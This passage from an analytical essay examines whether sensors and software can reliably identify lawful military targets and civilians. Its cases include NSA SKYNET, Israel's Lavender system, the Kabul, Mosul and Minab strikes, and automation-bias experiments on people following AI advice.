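| A known al-Qaeda compound | Can justify an attack | Residents, if its main use is civilian; Heller then allows an attack only during military use |
| Men of military age in an area of known terrorist activity | Never enough | Nearly every man who lives there |
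| "Consorting" with known militants | Never enough | Relatives, neighbours, shopkeepers |
| Armed men travelling by truck in an area al-Qaeda controls | Never enough | Guards, or villagers protecting themselves |
| "Facilitating" terrorist activity | Depends on the meaning | People who give fighters food, money or a bed |

According to UCLA's account, the three signatures that are "never enough" fail for lack of evidence, but they also seem legally inadequate. A drone could film a man having tea with a militant in perfect detail without showing that he fights. Better sensors can help with Heller's second test, on evidence, but not with his first, on law.

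It is hard to say how often these strikes killed the wrong people because, as Heller pointed out, the American government published neither the signatures nor the evidence behind them. Its way of counting the dead also hid mistakes. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes a New York Times report that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants, unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. If developers used such a count to score software or label its training examples, almost every man killed would count as a correctly identified combatant.

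The practice may still be in use. CNN reports that military officials briefing American lawmakers on recent strikes against boats admitted they didn't know the names of the people killed. They had labelled these people enemies killed in action because their behaviour matched intelligence on what the officials called terrorist activity.

### Learning from seven telephones

The best published numbers on software that looks for people by their behaviour come from leaked US National Security Agency slides, dated June 2012 and published in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015). The analysts were looking for couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. They had about 55 million telephone identifiers seen in Pakistan and could calculate 80 features of travel and calling habits for each one.

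They had only seven known couriers' telephones to learn from. They trained the software on six, tested whether it could find the seventh among other Pakistani telephones, and repeated this for each of the seven. They assumed that telephones drawn at random didn't belong to couriers, which introduces little error if couriers are rare. With the threshold set so that the software missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of 100,000 random telephones. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 99,000 of 55 million telephones.

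The analysts then added training examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping the mobile phones with "interesting" travel patterns. The false-alarm rate fell to 0.008 per cent, which would mean wrongly flagging about 4,400 phones across the whole population. Nobody knows how many couriers there were. If there were 1,000 (an invented figure), the improved software would find 500 of them, and about one flagged phone in ten would belong to a courier.

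Even these rates are rough. A false-alarm rate of 0.008 per cent among 100,000 telephones means eight telephones, and a miss rate based on seven couriers could easily be far off. For the new labels, the analysts kept telephones whose travel already looked interesting, so the software partly learned what interested the analysts. The software also did slightly worse with the extra examples than without them on a separate measure of how near the top of the list it placed the known couriers.

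Among the 500 highest-scoring telephones, 21 were already "tasked", apparently meaning that the agency had selected them for surveillance. Random selection would have produced fewer than one, so the scores were certainly related to tasking. But the other 479 could have belonged to undiscovered couriers or innocent travellers, and the agency could have been watching the 21 for reasons unrelated to couriers.

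A match needs interpreting. According to one slide, the highest-scoring telephone that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, who worked for Al Jazeera. The slide also lists him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, without giving evidence. A reporter who covers militants may well travel and make calls much as a courier does, so the software could have measured his behaviour correctly and still suggested the wrong role. Finding a real courier wouldn't settle the legal question either, because carrying ammunition to fighters may be direct participation in hostilities but, on Heller's account, carrying money isn't.

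In Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*, the data scientist Patrick Ball calls the agency's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in how it trained the software. The slides don't mention any strike, so they can't fully support the title's claim. Benton Institute's *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* quotes a former director of both the CIA and the National Security Agency, who said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". Metadata are records of who called whom, when and from where. His remark suggests that such records helped to select people to kill, but it doesn't show that SKYNET's scores did.

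### Who counts as an operative?

A later system reportedly did lead to strikes. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation first published by +972 Magazine, describes software that the Israeli military used in Gaza after October 2023. Its sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software, also called Lavender, gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, based on their resemblance to known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, it had marked about 37,000 people.

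About two weeks into the war, according to these officers, staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked. They found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved Lavender's lists for general use. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was a man, because the two groups' military wings have no women. That check could reveal that a woman had been marked by mistake, but not that a man was a civilian. At 20 seconds each, one reviewer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

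If the 90 per cent figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it had no affiliation with the group. With a sample of 300 people, chance alone would leave the true figure between about 86 and 93 per cent. The checkers' definition of "correct" is a larger source of uncertainty, because a person can be affiliated with Hamas without having a combat role. An officer who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training examples included civil defence workers, because the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. Software trained on those examples would tend to pick out more people who communicate like civil defence workers.

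B. said the army also lowered the threshold, attacking people with lower scores on days without enough targets. He said it sometimes defined an operative more broadly, and Lavender then flagged police officers and civil defence staff, who he thought didn't really endanger soldiers. A system with a lower threshold for rocket launchers mistakes more lorries for launchers, but everyone still agrees on what a launcher is. Lowering it for people seems to have changed the definition of a target as well. A score of 60 might mean a 60 per cent chance that a man is a fighter, or it might describe a man who is certainly a policeman and resembles a fighter in some ways, and the law treats these two cases very differently.

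The IDF denies much of this. In its reply to the Guardian, it says it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It calls Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and says it isn't a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. The IDF also says its directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm.

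Part of the disagreement may be between rules and practice, since directives can require an independent examination while tired officers spend 20 seconds on it. The denial of any predictive system is harder to reconcile with other evidence. Human Rights Watch (2024) cites a February 2023 presentation in which the head of data science at Israel's signals intelligence unit described machine learning "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. The organisation believes this was Lavender or a tool based on the same technology, but it could not document when or where the army used such tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. Fortune (2024) could not verify the claims of Abraham's sources, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says nobody can fully verify them without access to the systems. The existence of some such tool therefore seems well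 supported, but the evidence for the error rate and the review time comes from only a few people's accounts.

### Does watching for longer help?

A longer record of someone's behaviour doesn't always correct a mistaken first impression, although supporters of pattern-of-life analysis can fairly argue that it should. The best-known failure is the American strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021. Three days earlier, a bombing at the airport had killed 13 American troops and many Afghans, and intelligence warned of another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. Romo (2021) reports that as many as six drones followed one such car for eight hours, and that American forces had more than 60 pieces of intelligence indicating that an attack was imminent. The missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker carrying containers of water.

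In the botched US drone strike on a car in Afghanistan, people watched the video and drew the conclusions, so the case is evidence against human judgment at least as much as against machines. According to Central Command documents described in Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone strike*, analysts saw someone carefully load a package into the boot and judged from its size and the care taken that it was explosives. The Intercept (2021) adds that the driver also seems to have raised suspicion by picking up a laptop bag and driving a Corolla, a common car in Afghanistan. A Central Command review quoted by TribLive said the forces attacked in an "earnest belief" and on a standard of "reasonable certainty". After the strike, Central Command at first said that secondary explosions pointed to a large amount of explosives in the car, which seemed to confirm the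 analysts' mistaken judgment.

The Air Force inspector general, Sami Said, interviewed 29 people and blamed the strike on confirmation bias and poor communication. He found no violation of the laws of war and called the strike "an honest mistake", according to Stars and Stripes (2021).

Eight hours of video can make people more certain without making them better informed. In an invented example, one white Corolla in 1,000 carries a bomb, and analysts see the driver do ten things, each twice as likely for a bomber as for anyone else. If the ten are independent, each doubles the odds, and the probability of a bomb rises from 0.1 per cent to about 51 per cent. But if one innocent fact, such as a delivery job, explains all ten, the other nine add almost nothing after the first, and the probability is still only about 0.2 per cent. Analysts who count each one separately will believe the chance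 is about even. Many of the 60 pieces of intelligence may have had a similar weakness, because evidence that an attack is coming does little to show which car will be used.

New data about a person help when they could have been different if the person were innocent. Finding out who employed Ahmadi might have done more than another hour of video. Software has the same limitation, and war can make it worse by changing what behaviour means. A 2021 book by the head of the Israeli signals unit suggests that repeatedly changing telephones or addresses could raise a person's score. In October 2023, Israel ordered more than a million people in northern Gaza to leave their homes. If Lavender used changes of address as an indicator, it would have treated obedience to that order as a sign of secrecy. More records of people moving would have made that error look better supported.

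Said warned against generalising from Kabul, which he called a very unusual strike, carried out in haste and under high threat. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that his own account raises doubts about the methods of the whole drone programme. Other cases give this argument some support. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties, cites declassified documents showing that American forces struck a vehicle in May 2017 because of its speed, killing two children. The New York Times describes a 2015 strike in Ramadi, launched after observers saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object", which was in fact a child, into a fighting position. The newspaper found the case in an archive of more than 1,300 military assessments of reported civilian casualties. Because the archive covers only such reports, it shows that the error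 recurred but not how often analysts read behaviour correctly.

### A lead or a verdict?

There is still a serious case for analysing behaviour. When fighters wear no uniforms, an army has to infer who they are, and conduct is a better guide than age, sex or neighbourhood. Heller himself thinks that confirming someone's membership of an armed group requires tracking them over time, with intercepted communications and human sources. Watching for longer can also prevent hasty strikes, since observers may see that the suspected gunner only feeds the goats. B. defended Lavender for a different reason, which was that he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before.

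The people most exposed to error may get the least observation. Heller noted that signature strikes overwhelmingly hit low- and middle-ranking militants, who are unlikely to receive costly investigations, and that the strikes were often in areas where the Americans probably had few informants or intercepts. One of Abraham's sources said that verifying a target was worth an officer's time only if the target was a senior commander. A system that observes people for longer has a good argument in its favour, but much of the appeal of scoring a whole population is that nobody has to watch each person.

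The legal objection is that the software's label already contains the judgment that people are supposed to make. Sari shows that a commander can make that judgment about radars before launch, but with people, deciding who belongs in the category is most of the legal problem. If a developer includes a civil defence worker in the examples of "operatives", that choice affects every later score. A legal adviser who receives a name marked "Hamas operative, 87" can't reassess that conclusion about the person's status without the underlying evidence.

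This objection is strong when an army attacks on the basis of a score, but weaker when analysts use the score only to decide whom to investigate. The IDF's written procedures describe something like the second use, which works only if the analyst has evidence that didn't go into the score. For the man who visits the barn, that evidence might be the account of a witness who saw him load a rocket. Looking through his telephone records again would only repeat the inference that put him on the list.

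## Can sensors establish whether civilians are present?

Suppose a witness does see the man loading a rocket. He and the launcher are now both lawful targets, but a family of five lives next to the barn and nobody knows whether they are at home. Because the proportionality rule concerns expected harm, the commander has to rely on a forecast of how many of them a strike would kill. Even people who want a human to weigh those deaths against the military advantage may accept a forecast made by a machine. But if the forecast is zero, the commander has no expected deaths to weigh, and the person or machine that made the forecast has in practice decided whether the strike is proportionate.

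### How staff forecast civilian harm

The forecast comes from a collateral damage estimate. The French armed forces' doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), treats the method as an aid to the commander's decision, not a restriction on it. The American version follows an instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015), which covers no-strike lists, ways to reduce damage and the limits of the method. An earlier edition describes five levels of estimation. In the first four, staff validate the target and make a first assessment, consider the target's size, choose a weapon and refine the result. They estimate casualties only at the fifth level, using a table of population densities.

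For the barn, staff would start with the no-strike list, a register of places such as schools, hospitals and mosques that forces should normally not attack. The family's house probably isn't on it, because these lists don't cover ordinary homes. Staff would then check whether the weapon's blast and fragments could reach the house. If a smaller warhead or a delayed fuse would confine the damage to the barn, they might forecast no deaths and stop there. Otherwise they would look up how many people such a house usually holds at that hour.

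The number of people in a building can vary greatly with the time of day. A teaching slide by Van Hoofstat (2017) lists a casualty estimate of "D:250, N:12" for a headquarters, apparently meaning 250 people by day and 12 at night, and limits the attack to night-time. A family home would probably have more people in it at night. Because the table describes a typical building, staff also try to check it against drone video or reports from troops who can see the actual one.

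The estimate of civilian deaths can also affect who decides whether to strike. Until 2018, American doctrine included a casualty cut-off value, and a commander who expected more civilian deaths than that had to ask a higher authority. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, quoted by Defense Daily, thinks such a value is critical because without one nothing forces officers to discuss how many deaths are acceptable. The Pentagon responds that its estimates are rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with evidence from strikes. Sensitive targets go through a separate review, which the Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009) lists alongside the estimation method. Where approval depends on the estimate, one that is too low may leave a junior officer with a decision that a general should have made.

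In *Guest Post*, a summary of his research for the blog Lawfare, the law professor Gregory McNeal defends the American method, arguing that commentators on targeted killing overlook the rigorous steps staff follow. The New York Times compared military documents with its reporters' findings on the ground and concluded that American bombs nearly always hit what crews aimed at, but that predictions of the danger to civilians were often wrong. Both accounts can be true, because staff can follow every step carefully and still start from a wrong assumption about who is in a house.

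### Which inputs could machines improve?

Software could help with most of the inputs, though some facts would probably stay out of its reach.

| Input | Usual source | What software could improve | What may stay unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected sites | No-strike lists | Searching several lists at once and comparing them with new satellite images | A clinic that nobody has recorded |
| People per building | Density tables | Estimates for this village, season and hour | An unusual gathering |
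| Weapon effects | Tests and engineering models | Faster modelling of a particular building | Explosives stored inside |
| People there now | Drone video, troops nearby | Watching every screen and keeping a count over several days | People indoors or below ground |

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes existing software that searches a set distance around a proposed target for anything on the global no-strike list. Commanders can add other lists and repeat the check several times during targeting. The check is quick and doesn't depend on a tired officer remembering to look, but it finds a school only if someone has already listed the building as one.

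### Why absence is harder to establish than presence

A sensor can show that civilians are in a house by detecting one child at a window, but showing that the house is empty is harder. The sensor would have to cover every room, and the house would have to stay empty until the weapon landed.

A family may be in a house even when a sensor finds nobody, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that, before anyone looks, there is a 20 per cent chance that a family of five is in the house, and that otherwise it is empty. The sensor detects occupants 70 per cent of the time when they are there, and wrongly reports someone in an empty house 5 per cent of the time. Of 1,000 such houses, 200 contain a family and 800 are empty. The sensor finds nobody in 60 of the occupied houses and 760 of the empty ones. So when the sensor finds nobody, the chance that the family is there is 60 in 820, or 7.3 per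 cent.

The expected number of people present is 5 × 0.073, or about 0.37. That average is low, but a single strike will kill either nobody or, if everyone inside dies, a family of five. A weapon programmed to break off whenever it detects civilians would attack 820 of the 1,000 houses, including 60 that are occupied.

A second look helps if its errors are independent of the first look's. The sensor would then miss 18 of the remaining 60 families and again find nobody in 722 of the empty houses, which lowers the chance that a house where it found nobody is occupied to 18 in 740, or about 2.4 per cent. But if the sensor missed those 60 families because they were in the basement, it will miss them all again, and the chance stays between 7 and 8 per cent. A second drone with the same kind of camera wouldn't help either. A person at the door or a neighbour who knows that the family sleeps downstairs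 might help.

The initial estimate of how likely civilians are to be present matters as much as the sensor. If the chance that the family is at home rises to 60 per cent at night, the chance that they are there is still about 32 per cent after the same sensor finds nobody. Two files could therefore both contain the entry "no civilians observed" although the risk in one is more than four times the risk in the other.

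This also suggests why some places are much safer than others for using autonomous weapons. The ICRC notes that forces sometimes use barriers to keep civilians out of the area where such a weapon is active. If a fence reduces the starting chance that civilians are present to one in 1,000, the same sensor's report of an empty building lowers it to roughly one in 3,000, so most of the safety comes from the fence. In a village without a fence, the commander has to rely almost entirely on observation.

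### Mosul, March 2017

On 17 March 2017, Iraqi soldiers fighting to recapture Mosul from Islamic State (ISIS) asked for an air strike on two snipers on the second floor of a house. According to the official account, Isler's (2017) *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident*, coalition staff considered earlier reports of civilians in the area and chose a 500-pound bomb with a delayed fuse, expecting its effects to stay on the second floor. A later engineering analysis supported this expectation, finding that the bomb alone should have damaged at most 16 to 20 per cent of the building.

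The bomb set off explosives more than four times as powerful that ISIS had stored at the back of the house. The building collapsed and killed 101 civilians sheltering on its lower floors, as well as four people next door. Investigators couldn't establish what happened to another 36 people who may have been there. According to The Intercept (2020), an Iraqi colonel said searchers had removed 141 bodies, which is close to the sum of the two official figures.

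Iraqi soldiers had watched the area continuously for three days, including the house itself, and never saw civilians enter or use it. ISIS had knocked holes through the walls between buildings, so people could move around without going outside. Stars and Stripes reports that most of the residents were in the basement, and that they had chosen the house because it was the strongest one nearby. Bad weather that morning and over the two previous days had also left the coalition without the video it would normally use to check for civilians, according to WFAE's *Pentagon Reveals Results Of Probe Into Deadly Mosul Airstrike* (2017).

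Throughout the three days of watching, the same walls and floors hid the residents from everyone outside, so extra hours would have added little, as in the basement example. The estimate of the weapon's effects was probably right about the bomb, but it also left out something hidden, the explosives that nobody had seen.

Isler concluded that the officer who approved the strike was unaware of the civilians and could not have predicted their presence. The first claim is well supported, but the second is more doubtful because coalition surveillance had seen ISIS force families out of their homes in the district. Those families had to go somewhere, and a local man had invited them into his house, although the evictions might suggest that the district was emptying. An officer who knew about the evictions could have asked where the families had gone. There may have been little time to find out,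 though, since the snipers were shooting at Iraqi soldiers and this was the sixth of 81 strikes that day.

### Minab, February 2026

Two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). There is no final death toll, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. The Pentagon has not published its findings, so the account of its investigation comes from unnamed officials who took part in it.

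They say that the school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and that the targeting data still listed the school as a Guard facility. Satellite images show that by 2017 builders had finished walls and entrances separating the school from the compound. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. One American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

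The sensors had supplied evidence of a school about nine years before the strike. A device for detecting people might not have helped, because detecting people does not establish that they are civilians. If it had shown that the building was full on a Saturday morning, staff who believed the label would have mistaken the children for members of the Guard, and the building might have looked like a better target.

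Software played a part in how staff handled the old label. Central Command, which ran the attack, used Palantir's Maven software to do in minutes much of the work on target lists that had once taken hours. The officials said some staff relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information, though it isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times that Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target and has already found some anomalies.

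United Nations investigators give a partly different explanation. In September, they found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. They called the attack reckless and said there were reasonable grounds to consider it a war crime. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that they also concluded the missiles hit the intended building rather than going astray. The State Department rejected the findings. Both explanations could be partly true, because a report that a commander was present would be easier to believe about a building already listed as a Guard facility.

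### Wrong identity, stale data and unseen people

Both strikes killed more than 100 civilians, but a better sensor would not have made the same difference in each. The 2021 Kabul strike differed from both.

| Error | Case | What might have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong identity | Kabul, 2021: analysts took an aid worker for a bomber | Finding out who employed him |
| Stale data | Minab, 2026: the database listed a school as a military site | Checking a recent image, or connecting the analyst's note to the database |
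| Unseen people | Mosul, 2017: about 100 people were sheltering in a house | Asking where displaced families had gone |

A better detector of people addresses only the last of these errors, and only if the sensor can reach the people. The errors can also occur together. American forces approved an attack on al-Jinah, in Syria, after judging the expected death of one civilian proportionate. A general later told reporters that one civilian had died, probably a child. Airwars is sceptical of that count and reports that staff had failed to identify religious buildings in the area beforehand. A forecast of deaths is unreliable if it assumes the wrong kind of building, because a mosque may be nearly empty at one hour and full the next.

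### Can a tool that only informs still shape the judgment?

Decision-support software that only counts people and makes no recommendation is still open to a legal objection, because it selects what the commander sees and tends to leave out anything that nobody has turned into data. A program that labelled an attack "proportionate" would have the additional problem of comparing it with past cases, when the law requires a judgment about this particular attack. Like Maven in snow, a counting program may also do worst in unfamiliar situations, such as more than 100 people sheltering in one house. If the data are biased, the same mistake can recur in every estimate, and a commander who can't see how the program reached its count has little reason to doubt one estimate more than another.

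The count may therefore frame the legal question before the commander starts to think about it. There is some support for this objection in the report that some of Central Command's staff expected Maven to catch outdated data. They seem to have treated a tool for assembling information as if it had also checked it.

The reply is that better counts would save lives, and that without them commanders would have to rely on population density tables and tired observers. An army might have 100 possible targets like the family's house, 20 of them with a family of five inside. It strikes every house where its sensor finds nobody, and each strike kills everyone inside. A sensor that detects 70 per cent of the families misses six, so 30 people die. One that detects 90 per cent misses two, so ten die. It would be hard to defend giving up the better sensor because it might influence how a commander thinks.

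That reduction in deaths depends on the army using the better sensor to examine the same number of houses. If the extra confidence and speed lead it to consider 300 houses, the number of deaths returns to 30. The objection seems strongest to me here, because a count can change how many attacks commanders are willing to approve as well as how they judge each one. Some of the extra strikes might bring a real military advantage, but the better sensor would then have led to more attacks without reducing civilian deaths.

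Armies would also need to know when the counts were wrong. Defense Daily reports an argument for recalibrating the American estimates against the results of strikes. This would correct forecasts that are too low and give commanders more freedom where forecasts have been too high. But the true figures are hard to get. Most American investigations of reported civilian casualties never include a visit to the site, according to The Intercept, and The New York Times found hundreds of deaths that the military hadn't counted. Software trained on such records could learn to treat houses where nobody was visible as empty.

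### Changes in American policy

After the Kabul strike, the Biden administration expanded the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, whose work includes mapping where civilians are, assessing whether they are present and suggesting less dangerous ways to attack. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon dismantled most of these units. People with direct knowledge told the Los Angeles Times that staffing across several teams fell by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

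Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine, though they weren't compulsory, and the officials blame the lack of one on both the cuts and a decision to keep the team out of planning. They don't claim that a review would certainly have saved the school. A reviewer who checked only the main database would have found the same outdated label, but a recent satellite picture might well have led them to question it.

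Hegseth announced the formal investigation in March and said a general from outside Central Command would lead it, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). He promised to share the truth "when we have it". By October the report had been nearly complete for months, but his advisers planned to withhold it until at least after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was ongoing and doesn't appear to have released the findings since.

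The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the committee the report within 30 days of completing it. The Senate's draft would also seek the release of other civilian-harm investigations. Publishing these could help people who estimate collateral damage, as well as those seeking accountability, because an investigation may show what staff expected to happen and how far off they were.

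## What must a machine tell the person who decides?

Someone might have looked again at the school in Minab if its outdated label had included the date of the last image anyone had checked. Labels produced by target-identification software can also be hard to question. A reviewer who sees only "launcher, 92%" has little basis for accepting or refusing the label.

### Two reports on the same vehicle

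Suppose the software has found a vehicle beside the barn. The table uses invented details to show what a fuller report could add to the label, and which human decision each item could change.

| Item | What the report might say | Decision it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence | "In tests, 92 of 100 vehicles with this score were launchers" | Whether the identification is certain enough to act on |
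| Likeliest alternative | "Lorry carrying pipes" | How much certainty to require, and what to look for next |
| Evidence used | "Outline from one drone camera; no sign of firing" | Whether to seek a second, independent source |
| Age and source | "Image 40 minutes old; informant's report two days old" | Whether to look again before striking |
| Gaps in observation | "Rear of vehicle hidden; track lost for eight seconds" | Whether to wait or move the drone |
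| Match with test conditions | "No tests on vehicles under netting" | Whether to rely on the score at all |
| Civilians nearby | "Nobody seen outdoors; no view into the house; five people usually sleep there" | Which weapon and hour to choose, and whether the expected harm is excessive |

The most likely alternative identification can matter as much as the confidence score. Suppose a machine identifies two vehicles as launchers, each with a well-calibrated score of 92 per cent. If the first isn't a launcher, it is almost certainly an enemy ammunition truck, which is still a military objective. If the second isn't a launcher, it is almost certainly a school bus. A commander might reasonably strike the first vehicle and refuse to strike the second.

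The program that compares shapes can't supply several of these items, because it has no information about the informant or the family. Someone has to connect it to the target file and to whatever the force knows about the village. Where nobody has the information, the line should read "unknown", since a reader could easily take a blank line about civilians to mean that there are none. The gaps in observation are the hardest item to complete, because software can work out which parts of the yard no camera covered but can't list a basement that nobody has recorded.

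### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Explanation methods try to show how the software got from the evidence to the label. A common method for images is the heat map, which colours the parts that did most to raise a label's score. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German sensor maker Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, gives an example in a mock-up of a screen for submarine crews. The software can't classify a fishing boat as civilian or military. The heat map shows that a harpoon on the boat has raised the military score, so an operator can discount it. Another mock-up displays a warning when the software needs the user's help with a classification.

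These screens illustrate what an explanation could do, but they don't show how often it works. The harpoon is also an easy case, because anyone can see why a fishing boat might carry one. If the software mistook the lorry carrying pipes for a launcher, the heat map would probably highlight the pipes. The reviewer would see bright tubes on the back of a lorry, as they would expect with a launcher, and might feel more certain of the wrong label.

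*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) measured whether explanations help people catch software's errors. In the experiment, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice from software that was right 75 per cent of the time. On half the missions, students saw only how heavily the software weighted travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. On the other half, they also saw which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account and how it had calculated each score. An attentive student could then find a missed condition or a miscalculated effect by comparing the calculation with the map.

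With the fuller explanation, students accepted correct advice 91 per cent of the time, up from about 86 per cent. But they rejected wrong advice about as often as before (73 per cent, compared with 72). Over 100 missions, they would accept about four more correct recommendations and still follow about seven wrong ones. In targeting, an explanation with the same effects would help a force strike more launchers without sparing any more lorries.

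About half the students also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. The labels were accurate, since the advice was right 90 per cent of the time when the software was highly confident and 60 per cent when it was somewhat confident, but they did not help overall. Students rejected 74 per cent of the wrong advice when confidence was lower and only 64 per cent when it was higher. Tatasciore and her colleagues also describe an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots who saw the software's current confidence followed bad advice less often. Many of those pilots rejected the advice whenever confidence was low, even though it was sometimes right.

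*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, includes a more encouraging study, in which people accepted more right advice and rejected more wrong advice when they could see more of the software's reasoning. Results may differ between studies because some displays make errors easy to spot while others merely show more reasons to agree. A force would have to test its own display with wrong labels to find out which kind it has.

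### How often do people follow wrong advice?

Three studies come closer to the moment when a person identifies a target. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran simulated drone strikes with 135 students and then with 423 people online. On each of 12 missions, participants saw eight aerial pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

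When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67.3 per cent in the second. In the second, their first answers were right 65 per cent of the time, so the robot, which disagreed at random, was wrong in roughly two-thirds of those cases. After it disagreed, only 41.3 per cent of participants' answers were right. The robot had told them beforehand that it could make mistakes. Its appearance made little difference, since participants reversed 65.1 per cent of the time even when a plain machine gave its verdict in a text box.

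These rates are alarming, but the participants had good reason to be unsure. Their confidence in their first answers averaged only about 56 per cent, and nobody told them whether the robot had been right on earlier missions. Remembering symbols is also nothing like real military identification, as Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge. But the robot's verdict resembled a bare label in one important way, because participants could check it only against their own memory.

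*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment in which people had more information to work with. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. They learned which features to look for and practised five times with feedback. In each of the next ten rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft with some of its features partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered advice, which was sometimes wrong, and participants could change their answer.

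Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. People with a little background in AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice, at an estimated 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Telling participants that the AI had been extensively tested and trained, rather than that testing was still under way, raised the rate by less than two percentage points. These figures measure openness to advice better than misplaced trust, because a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake.

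In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) separately measured how often people followed wrong AI advice. They gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft's features against a guide. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. These figures are low partly because the totals include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice alone, after adjusting for differences such as age, skill in practice and background in AI, the estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

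The two groups also appeared equally reluctant to take good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, but these figures look unreliable. The analysis was supposed to include only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. If 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and received AI advice 44 per cent of the time, there would have been about 519 trials with advice. The analysis contains 516, nearly all of them, so it probably includes trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right and kept the same answer after the AI agreed would then have counted as rejecting correct advice.

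The result on wrong advice holds despite this problem. Wrong advice can only mislead someone who was right to begin with. Cadets scored 77 per cent in practice and the public 52 per cent, so the cadets probably had more chances to be misled, yet they were misled less often. This difference is harder to explain. It could come from the cadets' military training and education in AI, but the academy also selects its cadets, fewer than half of those invited took part, and they did the test three years after the public, when AI was more familiar.

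Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the comparison group hardly reacted to the description. This suggests that trained people would use a line about test conditions if the report contained one. But in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so using it didn't help.

People followed wrong advice much less often in the aircraft experiment, where they could check the features themselves, than in the drone experiment, where they couldn't. The tasks differ in too many ways for this to prove much, but it is some evidence for showing the reviewer the picture as well as the label.

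People may also be more guarded when a machine gives moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in military settings, participants often doubted that a robot adviser understood morality. One called it "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". This attitude fits a system in which machines perceive and people judge, but it could leave people less wary of a label that looks factual but already contains a legal conclusion, such as "Hamas operative".

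### Is there time to read more?

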